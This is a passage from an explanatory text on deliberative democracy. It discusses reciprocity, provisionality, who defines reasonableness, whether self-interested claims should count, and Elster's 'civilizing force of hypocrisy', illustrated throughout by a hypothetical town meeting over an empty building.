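Reasons must also be accessible, meaning that the people they address can understand their essential content. An appeal to the authority of revelation alone fails this condition. If a resident says that God told her in a dream to turn the empty building into a library, her neighbours cannot examine the claim. But she may say that her faith commands her to shelter strangers and add that people fall ill from sleeping in doorways, since anyone can assess the second point. Butcher describes a stricter rule, common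 among political liberals, that rejects any reason drawn from a person's overall view of the world and the good life.

Factual claims must be accessible too, which is difficult when they are technical. Suppose an engineer tells the meeting that closing the car park would send traffic past the school. Gutmann and Thompson think the residents may rely on her if she explains the basis of her conclusion in a way they can follow and they have some independent ground for trusting her, such as a good record or other experts with a motive to catch her mistakes. Officials may also use secret evidence if they have good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. The Bush administration relied partly on secret intelligence before invading Iraq in 2003. Critics later challenged the official case and found it inadequate, and Gutmann and Thompson concede that an earlier challenge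 would have been better.

People can't always settle the facts before they argue about values. *Democratic Theory as Practice* argues that empirical claims often rest on value judgements or imply them. For example, a survey that counts only people sleeping outdoors will find fewer homeless people than one that also includes families staying with relatives. Both figures may be accurate, but if the council presents one of them as the number of homeless people in town, residents need to question the definition as well as the arithmetic.

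Gutmann and Thompson apply reciprocity to *Mozert v. Hawkins*, a Tennessee case that a federal appeals court decided in 1987. A group of fundamentalist Christian parents wanted a public school to excuse their children from its standard reading programme because the books conflicted with their religion. The parents didn't want the school to teach children to use their imagination, judge critically or make choices in areas where the Bible gives the answer. They also didn't want the children to encounter certain ideas, including the dignity of persons, unless the teacher said the ideas were mistaken.

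The court refused the exemption, and Gutmann and Thompson defend the refusal. They argue that a public school may require lessons reasonably designed to prepare every pupil for the rights and duties of a citizen, and that the right these parents claimed would let any parent withdraw a child from any compulsory programme, however basic. Reciprocity ruled out their claim on the school, but they could still hold their beliefs and teach them to their children at home and in church.

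### Decisions and principles that stay open

Provisionality means that the conclusions and principles of deliberation must stay open to revision. A decision binds everyone for a time, but people must be able to challenge it later. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* gives two reasons for this. People make mistakes and learn things afterwards, and those who lose a vote will accept the result more readily if they have a chance of reversing it.

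Some decisions can't be reversed. Nobody could undo the invasion of Iraq, but people who kept disputing its justification could still hope to influence the reconstruction and the president's chances of re-election. In the town, the shelter's supporters might return after two years with figures showing that half the new parking spaces are empty. That would help whoever needs a bed by then, but not a person who died in the first winter. Telling losing residents that a decision is provisional is therefore a better answer when their needs can wait.

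Gutmann and Thompson treat their own principles as provisional too. Reciprocity, publicity (giving reasons in public) and accountability (officials answer to everyone their decisions bind) govern how people deliberate. Basic liberty, basic opportunity and fair opportunity limit what they may decide. All six are morally provisional, because new arguments or evidence may change them. They are also politically provisional, because citizens and their representatives may revise them through actual deliberation, just as they may revise a law.

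Gutmann and Thompson argue that a theory can let people reject its principles and still have principles. From within the theory, people can use some principles to challenge another, but they can't challenge all of them at once. Suppose a public official has a history of psychiatric illness. Publicity seems to favour disclosure, while basic liberty, which protects personal integrity, favours privacy. Citizens might hold liberty fixed and decide that publicity covers less than they had thought. On another occasion they might hold publicity fixed and reconsider liberty.

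The legal scholar Frederick Schauer thinks Gutmann and Thompson's theory makes public deliberation unnecessary. He argues that he can accept the conclusions in their book without any public deliberation, and that if he rejects those conclusions, he should also reject the deliberation the two theorists recommend. Gutmann and Thompson answer that their conclusions are normative hypotheses. A majority that dislikes a hypothesis hasn't refuted it, but someone with a better argument in a real debate might. This answer is fair but limited. The difference it implies between being outvoted and being wrong becomes important when a minority challenges the rules of the debate.

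Since many disagreements will persist, Gutmann and Thompson advise citizens to economize on them by seeking justifications for their policies that reject as little as possible of what their opponents reasonably believe. A supporter of the shelter could accuse the car park's supporters of selfishness, or she could grant that shops need customers and point out that eleven people have nowhere to sleep. The second argument leaves more room for the two sides to work together on something else. Likewise, an opponent of abortion shouldn't deny other essential medical care to a woman who has had one, and a defender of abortion rights shouldn't silence protesters outside a clinic.

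Economizing on moral disagreement can require one side to give up more than the other. In 2004 the two theorists proposed a compromise on same-sex unions. The state would give same-sex and heterosexual unions the same legal rights, but wouldn't require religious associations to recognize either. They acknowledged that some citizens would still insist on full legal recognition as marriage, including the name. The compromise denied those citizens part of the equality they sought.

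### Who draws the line

These requirements depend heavily on the word "reasonably". Gutmann and Thompson say that people seeking fair terms may reject segregation. A segregationist can answer that he is seeking fair terms too and that his critics have misjudged what is fair. Somebody then has to apply a standard of reasonableness to separate admissible reasons from inadmissible ones, and the two sides disagree about that standard.

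Suppose the chair of the town meeting asks everyone to speak about the good of the whole town and to keep to the three proposed uses of the building on the agenda. A man who sleeps rough asks why the council locked the building last winter while he lay on its steps. The chair rules him out of order. Nobody at the meeting voted for the chair's rule, and the man would break it by contesting it, because the rule itself isn't on the agenda.

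Kohn (2000), in *Language, Power, and Persuasion*, argues that something like this happens even without a chair. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she points out that speakers who examine one claim must take a background of meanings and customs for granted, and she thinks that background reflects earlier hierarchies. She concludes that reasonableness is a social construction that usually benefits those already in power. Her argument about language shows that every discussion starts from some unexamined background, but not whom that background favours. To show whom it favours, she relies on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's view that elites hold most of the skills a society counts as rational, and how true that is will vary between meetings.

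The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes a different objection in *The Democratic Paradox* (2000). She argues that the people Rawls calls reasonable are, in effect, those who accept the basic principles of liberalism. She thinks any political community has to exclude some views, and she too would exclude people who reject its basic principles. But she regards the exclusion as a political decision, and objects when liberals present it as a requirement of morality or reason. In her view, the excluded are then told that they reasoned badly, when they actually lost a struggle over the terms of common life. She holds that every consensus is the temporary result of somebody's dominance and always leaves somebody out.

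In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls says that people who reject constitutional democracy and its criterion of reciprocity will of course reject public reason, his term for the kind of argument citizens owe one another on fundamental questions. He adds that they may see politics as a relation between friends and foes. George Klosko, in *Rawls's Public Reason and American Society*, calls public reason's restriction on religious argument "an inescapably liberal idea". These remarks make it hard to present the restriction as neutral between liberals and everyone else, though they don't show that it is wrong.

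A critic can also accept reciprocity but dispute how its defenders apply it. The political theorist William Galston, himself a liberal, does this on behalf of the Tennessee parents. He imagines them telling their fellow citizens, in effect: if you could believe what I believe, you would want for your child what I want for mine, and if our positions were reversed, I would readily grant you the exemption I am asking for. This argument is reciprocal because the parents offer others the same terms they ask for, and people can follow it without sharing the parents' faith.

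Gutmann and Thompson admit that Galston's argument is better than any the parents or their supporters made. They still side with the court, though they think his argument would have more force before a school board, which could look for a different way of teaching the same civic ideas. Liberals applying the same standard to the same case thus disagreed about whether the parents' claim met it, so anyone who says that reciprocity excludes the parents is also taking a side in a dispute among reasonable people.

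In *Political Liberalism*, his review of Rawls's book of that name, the philosopher Michael Sandel questions public reason by considering the debate over slavery before the American Civil War. Senator Stephen Douglas wanted each territory to decide whether to allow slavery, and national politics to leave the moral question alone. Abraham Lincoln replied that leaving it alone made sense only if slavery wasn't a grave wrong. Sandel doubts that one can side with Lincoln without relying on the kind of contested moral view that citizens are supposed to set aside under public reason. A defender of Rawls will answer that equal citizenship is already a political value. But many Americans of the 1850s didn't think it covered enslaved people, and a rule allowing appeals only to widely shared political values might have favored Douglas's position.

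### Where a shared standard could come from

Cohen accepts that his procedure has substantive content. In *Procedure and Substance in Deliberative Democracy* (1996), he argues that people who owe one another acceptable reasons must, for example, protect religious liberty, because a believer who considers her religious duties binding can't accept ordinary public convenience as a sufficient reason to stop her from fulfilling them. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* makes the same concession about procedures generally. If majority rule is better than minority rule, it must be for moral reasons that refer to the freedom and equality of persons.

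This reply refutes the charge that deliberative democrats hide their values, since they state them openly. An objector who favors pure aggregation and counts every adult's vote once also relies on a commitment to equality. Mouffe could accept this and say that Cohen has now described his political commitments honestly. She and Cohen would still disagree about whether he can give reasons for them. He can give reasons to anyone who regards other people as equals, but none that the contemptuous fifteen are bound to accept.

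Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, describes how a standard might arise without anyone setting it. He distinguishes disagreement about whether a consideration is true, or how much weight it deserves, from disagreement about whether it is relevant. People who argue about a policy and fail to agree may still learn which considerations the others treat as relevant. In the town, residents disagree about whether a grocer's livelihood outweighs a homeless person's need for a bed, but hardly anyone dismisses the need for a bed as irrelevant. The considerations that people accept as relevant gradually form a shared set, and citizens can later demand that officials use it to justify policies.

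For Pettit, this depends on a norm that people should offer only considerations that nobody in the group can dismiss as irrelevant. An instruction may establish the norm, as with a jury, but people often enforce it themselves by deriding anyone who breaks it. Two kinds of interest tend to pass. Some are convergent, such as the interest that everyone in a block of flats has in clean stairs. Others are concordant, such as each person's interest in being free to paint her own flat, which she is happy for the others to have too. Pettit wants ordinary people to set standards in discussions that don't end in a decision, so that nobody can hold out for a concession. Officials then decide within those standards.

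Pettit cites the United States as evidence that such standards exist even in a bitterly divided country. Americans share the assumptions that disaster victims should receive public help, that women and men are equals at work, and that separate doesn't count as equal. He grants that some shared standards exist for historical reasons and may have little merit, such as giving every state the same number of senators.

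Pettit's account partly answers Mouffe, since many people contribute to the standard and no philosopher dictates it. But power still affects how the standard is enforced. A large group can deride a small one more effectively than the small one can deride it, so a consideration may drop out because few people support it. Pettit also says that the Americans who share these standards are the 99 percent who are "willing to live on equal terms with others". That may well be the right place to draw the line, but he draws it before the process he describes begins.

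Pettit argues that a new movement must either use familiar terms or invent terms that all sides accept, and that discriminatory proposals are therefore unlikely to succeed. The same requirement can block a just proposal. If "all sides" in the 1850s included slaveholders, abolitionists had no argument against slavery that slaveholders were sure to find relevant. Leaving slaveholders out would have required someone to decide beforehand whose agreement mattered.

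### Challenging the standard from inside

In *An Interview with Amy Gutmann*, Gutmann (2001) openly describes the circularity. The deliberative process determines the content of the principles, which are then used to evaluate the process. A citizen may object to the reasonableness standard, but Gutmann and Thompson require the objection itself to satisfy reciprocity, so an appeal by people the standard excludes is judged by that same standard.

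How much a standard for acceptable reasons restricts dissent depends on what it takes to satisfy it. For Gutmann and Thompson, a reason passes if people seeking fair terms could not reasonably reject it, even if the actual audience does. An abolitionist's case against slavery could therefore pass in a hall full of slaveholders. Pettit's standard consists of what people actually recognize as relevant, so the same case fails until enough of them accept its relevance. Gutmann and Thompson's standard leaves more room for dissent, but in practice someone in the hall has to judge what people could reasonably reject, and that person may share the prejudice being challenged.

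A challenge can still succeed if the challengers accept the principle but dispute how others apply it. Galston defends the parents in this way, and the American campaigners against school segregation argued similarly. The Supreme Court had held in 1896 that separate facilities could be equal. The campaigners accepted the principle of equality but denied that separation was compatible with it, and in 1954 the Court agreed with them about schools. Pettit now lists their assumption among shared American standards, but it was once a challenge to the official one.

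Deliberation itself is open to challenge. Gutmann and Thompson would consider a proposal that the town stop holding meetings and let interest groups bargain, if its proponent argued that bargaining usually produces terms that everyone bound by them can accept. They even allow that someone might replace all their principles at once, including reciprocity, by proposing a better moral basis for handling disagreement, but they refuse to give up moral justification itself. They argue that a person who says politics is nothing but power gives other citizens no reason to listen to him. If he has the power, he may not care. Provisionality has no effect on him, or on the contemptuous fifteen as long as they simply insist on getting their way.

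The man who slept on the steps has a better chance than they do, because he was challenging the agenda. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* recounts a dispute over health care in Oregon in the early 1990s that shows how such a challenge can work. A state commission had to ration treatment under Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. It ranked several hundred conditions and treatments, mainly by cost and benefit, and put capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and revised the list.

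The meetings were supposed to discuss priorities within a fixed budget. Some participants objected that rationing applied only to the poor, so any ranking would help some poor people at the expense of others. To remove that unfairness, they had to ask for a larger budget, which was outside the agreed agenda. They also had to appeal, at least implicitly, to a principle of justice that not everyone accepted. When legislators saw which treatments the projected budget would cut, they found more money for the programme, which reduced the unfairness but did not remove it.

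The participants went outside the agenda, and a stricter chair might have stopped them, but they gave a reason that others could examine. Gutmann and Thompson's account doesn't separate the effect of the fairness argument from that of the legislators' alarm at the cuts, so the case is better evidence that a challenge can get past a procedural limit than that it succeeded on reasons alone. The poor citizens most affected by the policy were largely absent from the meetings, so others had to object for them.

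Officials reopened the ranking because the public was angry and they could no longer defend it. That anger influenced them whether or not each complaint would have met the test of reciprocity. Someone whose reason the chair can't yet recognize may also have to begin with a protest outside the hall. Gutmann and Thompson can justify the protest afterwards if it leads to an argument that others could not reasonably reject, but the protester has to act before anyone inside has agreed that the argument meets that standard.

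## Whether self-interested claims should count

The shopkeeper who wants parking outside his shop has a stake in the empty building, and so does the man who slept on its steps. Each could tell the town meeting how the decision would affect him. Deliberative democrats disagree about how the other residents should treat such claims, and some think that neither man should argue from his own interests.

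### The case for keeping self-interest out

Cohen's argument about bare preferences applies to personal benefits too. A resident who defends a law by saying that it benefits her gives those it burdens no sufficient reason to accept it. She might answer that anyone in her position would need the same help. That is a better argument, but it depends on a principle about what people owe to anyone with such a need, so a stranger could make it just as well. On the exclusionary view, every successful argument from self-interest depends on a principle of this kind, so people may as well argue about the common good from the start.

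Exclusionists also worry about what self-interest does to discussion. People who come to a meeting to get something have a motive to exaggerate their needs and little motive to change their minds. Mansbridge's *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* (2006) traces this worry through several European thinkers. In the 1920s, the German jurist Carl Schmitt distinguished discussion from negotiation and said discussion required freedom from selfish interests. Habermas, in an early book from 1962, lamented that organized interests had replaced reasoned agreement with haggling. Hannah Arendt compared voters who press their private interests on a representative to blackmailers. More recently, Benjamin Barber and Elster argued that people who deliberate should speak only as "we".

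### What people lose when nobody may say "I"

Jane Mansbridge, an American political theorist, agrees in *Practice–Thought–Practice* (2003) that the good of the group should guide public discussion and that arguments about it should usually carry the most weight. But she thinks people must be able to talk about their own interests too. She and eight co-authors developed this position in *The Place of Self-Interest and the Role of Power in Deliberative Democracy* (2010), which argues that self-interest, suitably constrained, belongs in deliberation.

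One reason to count self-interested claims is that people can't share gains and losses fairly unless they know what each person stands to gain or lose. Mansbridge imagines a couple in which one partner has a good job offer in Chicago and the other has one in Boston. If they may discuss only what is good for the family, they will probably argue about what is best for the children, with an intensity neither understands. Whoever gives up a job may then get nothing in return, because neither has acknowledged the loss.

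People also need discussion to find out what their interests are. In what Mansbridge calls the Abilene paradox, every member of a group goes along with a plan that none of them wants, because each thinks the others want it. One honest objection would prevent this. Opponents can help as well as friends, since they know how a proposal would harm them and may have thought of a less harmful alternative.

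Mansbridge's most political reason concerns who defines the common good. Workers may believe that whatever helps the firm helps them, because their employer has always said so. If they compare experiences and question him, they may find that their interests differ from his. The discussion then leads to more open conflict, which Mansbridge counts as an improvement if the conflict already existed and nobody had noticed. A rule against speaking from self-interest would have made the conflict harder to discover.

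These benefits are plausible, but Mansbridge acknowledged in 2003 that there was little evidence of how deliberation changes people's understanding of their interests. She discusses Porto Alegre, a Brazilian city where residents helped decide the public-works budget. One delegate there reported learning to think about the whole city as well as their own district. Mansbridge welcomes such changes, but she wants researchers to ask whether training in solidarity also led some participants to overlook their own needs.

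### Four ways to agree

Mansbridge and her co-authors allow people to favour an outcome partly because it is good for them, but limit how they may pursue their interests. Participants must respect one another as equals, listen, speak truthfully and look for fair terms that they can justify to the others. They must not use coercive power, meaning force or the threat of a sanction. In *Deliberative and Non-Deliberative Negotiations*, Mansbridge describes four kinds of agreement that she considers deliberative, although earlier theorists had excluded them.

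In the simplest case, convergence, discussion leads everyone to the same outcome and nobody has to trade anything. For example, people at a town meeting might argue about materials for a new fire station until someone mentions a sale in the next town, and then everyone wants to buy them there.

In an incompletely theorized agreement, people support the same outcome for different reasons and leave the differences unresolved. An angling club and a group of parents might both want a limit on what a factory puts into the river, the anglers because of the trout and the parents because their children swim there. Both groups can support the limit without agreeing on which reason matters more.

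In integrative negotiation, people look behind each other's opening demands for a solution that gives both what they want. Mansbridge borrows an example from the management theorist Mary Parker Follett. One reader in a library wants the window open because the room is hot, and another wants it shut because of the draught, so they open a window in the next room. Each has a selfish reason to ask what the other actually wants, since satisfying the other person with a smaller concession leaves more for oneself. But this only works because the readers care about different things. If one wanted a warmer room and the other a cooler one, opening the window next door wouldn't help.

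Once people have found all the joint gains, anything more that one of them gets must come from someone else. In a fully cooperative distributive negotiation, they are open about what they want and look for a fair division, without bluffing or holding out. Suppose a university department can appoint one new lecturer, and two specialisms need one equally. The department might give this post to one specialism and promise the next to the other. The staff in the second specialism lose something now, but they can accept the arrangement as fair.

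All four exclude threats, because a threat makes refusing an offer worse without making the offer any fairer. If the larger specialism got the post by threatening to block everyone else's promotions, the result would show only that it could do more damage. But Mansbridge doesn't mind if one member has far more influence than the others, provided it comes from good arguments. She calls the absence of coercive power a regulative ideal, a standard people should aim at even though they can never fully meet it.

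This is stricter than Habermas's account of fair bargaining, which permits threats if everyone has an equal chance to make them. It is also stricter than Mansbridge's 2006 position that even haggling could be part of deliberation if the parties were free, equal and honest. In the later paper she still thinks democracies need non-deliberative negotiations and decisions, but she judges them by other standards, such as whether the parties have equal power. For example, a majority vote coerces the losing side, but giving everyone an equal vote makes that coercion easier to defend.

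Mansbridge also suggests that bargaining can increase respect between the parties. She cites Elster's finding that members of constituent assemblies bargained more behind closed doors, and a study by Jürg Steiner and his colleagues in which legislators in four countries expressed more respect for others' claims in closed sessions. These findings don't show that bargaining caused the respect, since privacy may have encouraged both. Warren, Mansbridge and colleagues say that closed meetings, long periods in office and side-payments can help politicians negotiate but may conflict with democratic principles.

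### Information, reasons and justifications

Suppose a factory dries its products in ovens that give off fumes. At night the still air holds the fumes over nearby houses, so the council proposes to ban using the ovens at night. A worker on the night shift says the ban will cost her £60 of her £400 weekly wage. The factory's owner says it will cost him £300,000 of his £2 million annual profit.

People who ask whether such statements should "count" may be asking whether the council can use them as information about the rule's effects, whether each loss is a reason against the rule to be weighed against other reasons, or whether a loss is enough on its own to justify rejecting the rule. Much of the disagreement disappears once people separate these three questions.

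Cohen and Joel Rogers, in *Power and Reason* (2003), reply to Mansbridge that deliberation has always allowed people to state their self-interest as information. A policy may be justified because it accommodates everyone's interests fairly or helps those in greatest need, and nobody can tell whether it does either without knowing people's interests. But "this policy is in my interest" is not itself a reason for adopting it.

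Mansbridge goes further and counts it as deliberation even when people pursue a deal for their own benefit. The night worker may press for a version of the rule that protects her wages simply because she needs the money. But Mansbridge also requires the terms to be fair to the owner and to the people who breathe the fumes.

| Use of the worker's statement | What follows from her £60 loss | Cohen and Rogers | Mansbridge |
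|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The council knows what the rule costs night workers | Accept | Accepts |
| Reason with limited weight | Her loss counts somewhat against the rule | Only through a principle such as fairness or need | Accepts, within fair terms |
| Sufficient justification | Her loss is enough to defeat the rule | Reject | Rejects |

The remaining disagreement, over reasons with limited weight, is smaller than it looks. If fairness requires the council to accommodate everyone's interests, that principle gives the worker's interest some weight. The two sides differ more over who has to invoke the principle. Suppose the worker states her loss and says nothing more. In Mansbridge's view, she has made a claim that the others should answer, while in Cohen and Rogers's view, she has given them information that someone still has to turn into an argument. Cohen's ideal procedure allows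 a group to reject a proposal that nobody has defended with acceptable reasons, so the worker could lose because neither she nor anyone else made that argument.

The political scientist Archon Fung and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright propose a model of local participation in which people should vote for the most reasonable option, even if another would serve them better. Discussing the model in 2003, Mansbridge objected that this standard would condemn much of what voters do in existing democracies. On what she calls the adversary view of democracy, people may vote for their own interests when they can't find a common good, provided that each wins some of the time. Self-interest may then be a sufficient reason for a person's vote, though the resulting law gets its legitimacy from the fairness of the procedure.

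Mansbridge admits that real elections fit neither view neatly. If 60 voters choose what benefits them and 40 choose what they think is best for the town, the total measures neither personal benefit nor opinion about the common good. The political philosopher Brian Barry proposed that everybody vote from self-interest, so that the count would at least roughly indicate which policy benefits most people. Mansbridge notes that his proposal didn't catch on, and she doubts that Fung and Wright's will convince every voter either.

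### Would silence be neutral?

Suppose the chair strikes both statements about the factory from the record because they are self-interested. The rule is neutral in form, since it treats the worker and the owner identically. But without the statements, the council can't see that the same 15 percent loss of income would leave the owner with £1.7 million a year and the worker with £340 a week, on which she might fall behind with her rent.

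The owner also has other ways to get his loss into the discussion. A consultant's report may describe it as a fall in local output, and a business association may mention the town's competitiveness. The worker's £60 probably doesn't appear in either. If she can't mention it, the council may never learn that the rule affects wages. The filter harms her more than him, even though the chair applied it evenly.

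Cohen and Rogers wouldn't defend this filter, because it removes information that their own view requires. The exclusionist's better reply is to let both speakers give the figures and then ask each to restate the complaint as a claim about fairness. The worker can say that the town shouldn't make its lowest-paid residents bear the cost of cleaner air for everyone. The owner can say that if the whole town benefits, the whole town should help pay, or that the council should apply the same rule to his competitors. Others can now examine these claims, and they may find the worker's more convincing because she has so much less to spare.

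Recasting can also expose an assumption in the owner's claim. He measures his loss by assuming that he may release fumes over people's houses without paying. If the baseline is clean air instead, the rule ends a benefit that his neighbours have been giving him involuntarily. Cohen and Rogers acknowledge that advantaged people can defend self-serving proposals in general terms by treating the existing distribution as the baseline and not discussing it. The worker's night pay depends on the same fumes, so the neighbours can raise this point against her too, but she can still appeal to need.

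The reply shows that the worker can still make her case in principle even if self-interest is not a reason in itself. It doesn't show that she can recast her claim as easily as the owner, who can hire someone to do it. Cohen and Rogers say there was no sign in the projects Fung and Wright studied that members of disadvantaged groups were reluctant to state their interests or were criticized for doing so. In Porto Alegre, for example, one activist said openly that his district had part of its street paved and would go back for more. But people in these meetings could speak freely of their own interests, so the evidence can't show what would happen if a chair stopped them. Cohen and Rogers also point out that the editors chose their cases to illustrate a model, not to test it.

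Once the parties have disclosed these figures, they might find a better rule. The neighbours want clean air at night, the worker wants her £60, and the owner wants to keep up production. If the factory ran its ovens by day and used the night shift for packing, all three could have most of what they want. Suppose the change costs £80,000 a year. They might agree that the owner should pay £50,000 because the fumes are his, and the council £30,000 because the town benefits. Finding the new schedule is an integrative negotiation, and dividing the bill is a distributive one. Neither could begin if nobody were allowed to say what they would lose under the original rule.

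The negotiation stays deliberative only if the owner doesn't use his power to leave. He might say, "If you pass this rule, the factory will close." If his annual profit were only £200,000, that could be an honest warning, because the rule would leave him losing £100,000 a year. If his profit were £2 million, he would be choosing to close a factory that still made money, and the council would have good reason to take his statement as a threat. Residents would need to see his accounts to tell which case applied. Even if they showed a large profit, he might intend to leave because he could earn more in another town, not be trying to frighten anyone. Letting the worker speak about her wages doesn't limit the owner's power to leave.

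## How speaking in public changes what people ask for

A resident who is allowed to speak about her own interests still has to present them to people who don't share them. Elster and Goodin both think this changes what she asks for. In Elster's reconstruction of Habermas, it eventually changes what she wants as well.

### Why some demands stay unspoken

Elster finds two premises behind the idea that public debate improves people's preferences. The first is that nobody in a political debate can argue that the town should build a car park just because it would suit him. He can state that preference, but it isn't an argument, because it gives the others no sufficient reason to agree. The second is that someone who keeps appealing to the common good will come to care about it.

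In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster adds practical reasons for keeping selfish demands quiet. A speaker who openly appeals to his own benefit persuades nobody, and others may shun him, which weakens him in the next debate. The first reason applies even to a private conversation between two people, while the second depends on who is listening and what they disapprove of.

The political scientist Daniel Naurin points out in *Taking Transparency Seriously* that if everyone thought politics was only about getting as much as possible for oneself, nobody would bother to pretend otherwise. Some people must therefore care about the public good, though Elster thinks a small number may be enough to make many others imitate them out of self-interest. In Naurin's view, publicity increases the penalty for breaking an existing norm against selfishness. He measures publicity by how varied an audience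 is, so a speech to a thousand like-minded members of an organization is less public than one to fifty people who include opponents, possible allies and independent experts. A motorist who says "we want parking" at a drivers' club, for example, will probably get applause.

Elster grants that, on its own, the first premise shows only that people must pay lip service to the common good.

### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

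Lip service can still affect what people propose. Suppose the shopkeeper wants sixty parking spaces reserved for his customers. He can't say so openly, so he argues that the town needs parking for people who find walking difficult. Someone then asks why only his customers may use it. To stay credible, he proposes sixty spaces open to everyone, with the nearest twelve for disabled drivers. He cares no more about disabled drivers than before, but his proposal would now give them twelve spaces.

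Elster calls this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". Listeners become suspicious if a speaker's impartial argument leads exactly to what he already wanted, so he has an incentive to support a policy that differs somewhat from his favourite. Naurin describes a second constraint, consistency. If the council later suggests moving the disabled bays from the shop to the clinic, the shopkeeper will look like an opportunist if he suddenly stops caring about people who can't walk far.

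Both constraints work only if audiences punish hypocrites. *The Function of Hypocrisy Norms* explains the norm against hypocrisy as a way to make falsely signalling commitment to a social norm riskier. If the shopkeeper could profess concern for disabled drivers without risking punishment for hypocrisy, his neighbours would learn nothing from hearing it.

The civilizing effect of hypocrisy depends on how far a speaker has to move from his original demand, and Elster expects him to move as little as he can. His example is the right to vote, which many societies have restricted to people with property. Rich people who defend such a rule invite suspicion, but a literacy test looks more impartial and excludes many of the same people. Suppose that 40 men in a district of 100 own property, and that 36 of them can read, along with 10 of the other 60. Replacing the property rule with a literacy test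 takes the vote from four owners and gives it to ten men without property, while the other fifty without property remain excluded. The outcome is a little fairer, but those fifty may now find their exclusion harder to attack, because its defenders can justify it on grounds of competence.

In the United States, Elster writes, supporters of literacy tests for immigrants usually said that the tests would select people on individual merit. Upper-class nativists actually wanted to keep out people from central and south-eastern Europe, many of whom could not read, and organized labour feared that unskilled workers would lower wages. Both groups thus used an acceptable public reason to get a policy close to the one each wanted.

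### Two rankings in one person

In Goodin's account of self-laundering, people can ask for different things in public without pretending, because they hold several preference orderings at once and different institutions bring out different ones. Shopping brings out private preferences, while elections and legislatures are supposed to bring out preferences about the community. Goodin doesn't regard any of these orderings as a mistake that discussion corrects. A resident may want parking when she thinks as a driver and a shelter when she thinks as a citizen. She holds both preferences, so she can support the shelter at a public meeting without lying or changing her mind.

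Goodin's most vivid evidence comes from village meetings in Thailand. Anthropologists found that villagers' final votes on public works differed substantially from how they had said they would vote, and that community-centred values became more important as deliberation went on. Goodin reports this at second hand, without saying how many villages or votes it covers or whether villagers could see one another vote. If they could, some may have voted for the community's project to keep their neighbours' good opinion. Others may have learned something about the projects. The meetings seem to have changed votes, but to show that they did so by bringing out a different ordering of preferences, a researcher would have to compare villages that voted openly with villages that voted in secret, and find out what villagers had learned about the projects.

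Goodin offers two explanations of self-laundering. The first is that people identify with the role of citizen and are disposed to act on the preferences that go with it. The second concerns why anyone votes. Suppose a voter in a national election would gain £1,000 if her side won, and has one chance in a million of casting the deciding vote. Her expected gain is a tenth of a penny, less than the bus fare to the polling station. Goodin concludes that selfish preferences about the result can't explain why she votes, but the satisfaction of doing the right thing can, because she gets it whether or not her vote makes a difference.

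However, a bigot can enjoy voting against people he despises just as a conscientious voter can enjoy doing right, even if his vote changes nothing, and he gives up no more for that pleasure than she does for hers. Goodin mentions in a note that having so little effect on the result may make people more fanatical in politics than in private life. His argument also weakens as the electorate shrinks. In the town, the car park leads the shelter by only two first preferences, so a selfish voter there has some reason to turn out. Elster, by contrast, thinks much of what he says about debate fits firms and local communities better than whole countries.

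Goodin also cites research on American elections, which found that voters reward governments more for a healthy national economy than for improvements in their own finances. He attributes this to public spirit, but acknowledges that the researchers explained it differently. A selfish voter might do the same if she thought the national economy was a better guide than her latest pay rise to the government's competence, and so to her own future income.

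Goodin's example of how people treat the future is harder to explain by self-interest. A person may reasonably value a future benefit less because she might not live to enjoy it. On mid-twentieth-century figures, the risk of death alone justified a yearly discount of about 0.4 percent for a forty-year-old American and 2.15 percent for an Indian of the same age. If those rates stayed constant, a benefit of 1,000 in twenty years would be worth about 923 to the American today and 653 to the Indian. Yet people vote for projects that will bring little benefit until long after they are dead. Some may be thinking of their own grandchildren, but Goodin thinks they are judging as members of a society that will outlive them.

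Self-laundering deals better with selfishness than with malice. Goodin admits that "principled malevolence" would survive it, since a person who thinks contempt for homeless people is right can express it as a citizen with a clear conscience. Officials would then have to do the filtering, so he wants institutions that give them enough freedom to override a mistaken demand but let voters remove them later if they still disapprove. This may work when voters will later be grateful, but those who are proud of their bigotry will vote the official out.

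Goodin accepts that a legislature would be maintaining a "polite fiction" if his rules of parliamentary courtesy led it to ignore racist motives everyone knew about. But he values the fiction because people give and deny dignity largely through symbols. He cites the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who reported that symbolic gestures mattered more than material interests to racial discrimination in the American South. Bigoted voters may therefore resent a representative who votes as they wish but isn't allowed to say why.

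### Whether people come to mean what they say

Elster compares the premise that professed concern becomes real with the philosopher Blaise Pascal's advice to unbelievers to behave as if they believed until belief followed. He stresses that this premise is psychological, so it could be false even if nobody can argue selfishly in public.

One possible explanation is dissonance reduction. People feel uncomfortable when they say one thing and think another, and they can relieve the discomfort by changing what they think. Elster calls this a "dangerous argument" for a deliberative democrat, because dissonance reduction doesn't tend to produce autonomous preferences. He admits he can't define autonomy positively, but he roughly means that a preference doesn't come from an irrelevant cause, such as a wish to be like other people or attachment to what one has always done.

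Suppose one of the fifteen contemptuous residents can't say what he really thinks, so he spends a month talking about fairness to homeless people and ends up supporting the shelter. His new preference is better than his old one, and it helps the people who need beds. But if the chair had assigned him to speak for the car park instead, the same discomfort at saying things he didn't believe might have made him keener on parking. If he would have come to believe whatever he was saying, his support for the shelter isn't evidence that the shelter is the right choice.

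Elster thinks the theory must instead rely on the power of reasons to break down prejudice and selfishness. "By speaking with the voice of reason," he writes, "one is also exposing oneself to reason." Once the resident has said that the town should help people in need, a neighbour can ask him why a man sleeping on the steps doesn't qualify. The resident then has to find a relevant difference, give up the principle or extend it to the man.

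Elster's example of such a change concerns organ transplants. Many people think doctors should not take organs from a dead person if the family has religious objections. But the state already carries out autopsies after suspicious deaths despite such objections. If investigators may cut open a body to find out how someone died, doctors arguably may do so to save a life. A person who accepts this because saving lives matters most may then be asked whether doctors may kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. If she is horrified, she has to qualify her principle. Both times, she changes her view because she sees what it implies for another case.

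Elster thinks people change fundamental preferences in this way less often than they change their beliefs about facts. When members of a group have different information, they can make a better decision by pooling it, and someone may abandon a policy without changing what she wants. A driver who learns that the car park across the road is half empty may stop asking for another, even if she is no less selfish than before.

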